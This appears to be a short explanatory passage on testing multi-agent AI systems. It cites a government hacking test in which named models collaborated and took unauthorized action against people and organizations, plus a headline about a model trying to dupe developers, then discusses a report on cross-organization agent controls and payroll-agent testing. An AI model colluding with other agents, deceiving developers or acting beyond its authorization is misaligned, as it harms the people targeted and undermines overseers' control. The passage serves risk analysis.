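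In tests of hacking ability by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Mythos collaborated with other agents, according to ITPro's *Anthropic's Mythos AI tried to dupe devs in social engineering attack*. In 10 test runs, the institute found that Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took unauthorized action against people and organizations. Observing agents collaborate does not establish that collaboration made the outcome worse. Establishing that would require a comparison with agents that could not communicate.

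*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for Australia's AI Safety Institute, distinguishes three situations: one organization controls every agent, several organizations share an environment under agreed rules, or agents meet on the open internet with no central authority. It warns that interactions across organizations can produce failures that no single organization's controls can address, and it identifies multi-agent evaluation as one of the gaps that researchers and standards bodies need to fill.

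The payroll tests assume that one firm controls every agent. If the outside accountant also uses an agent, the firm can stop its own mail agent from contacting the accountant's agent during a test. But unless the accountant cooperates, the firm can't run that agent alone, inspect its tools or find out when its model changes.
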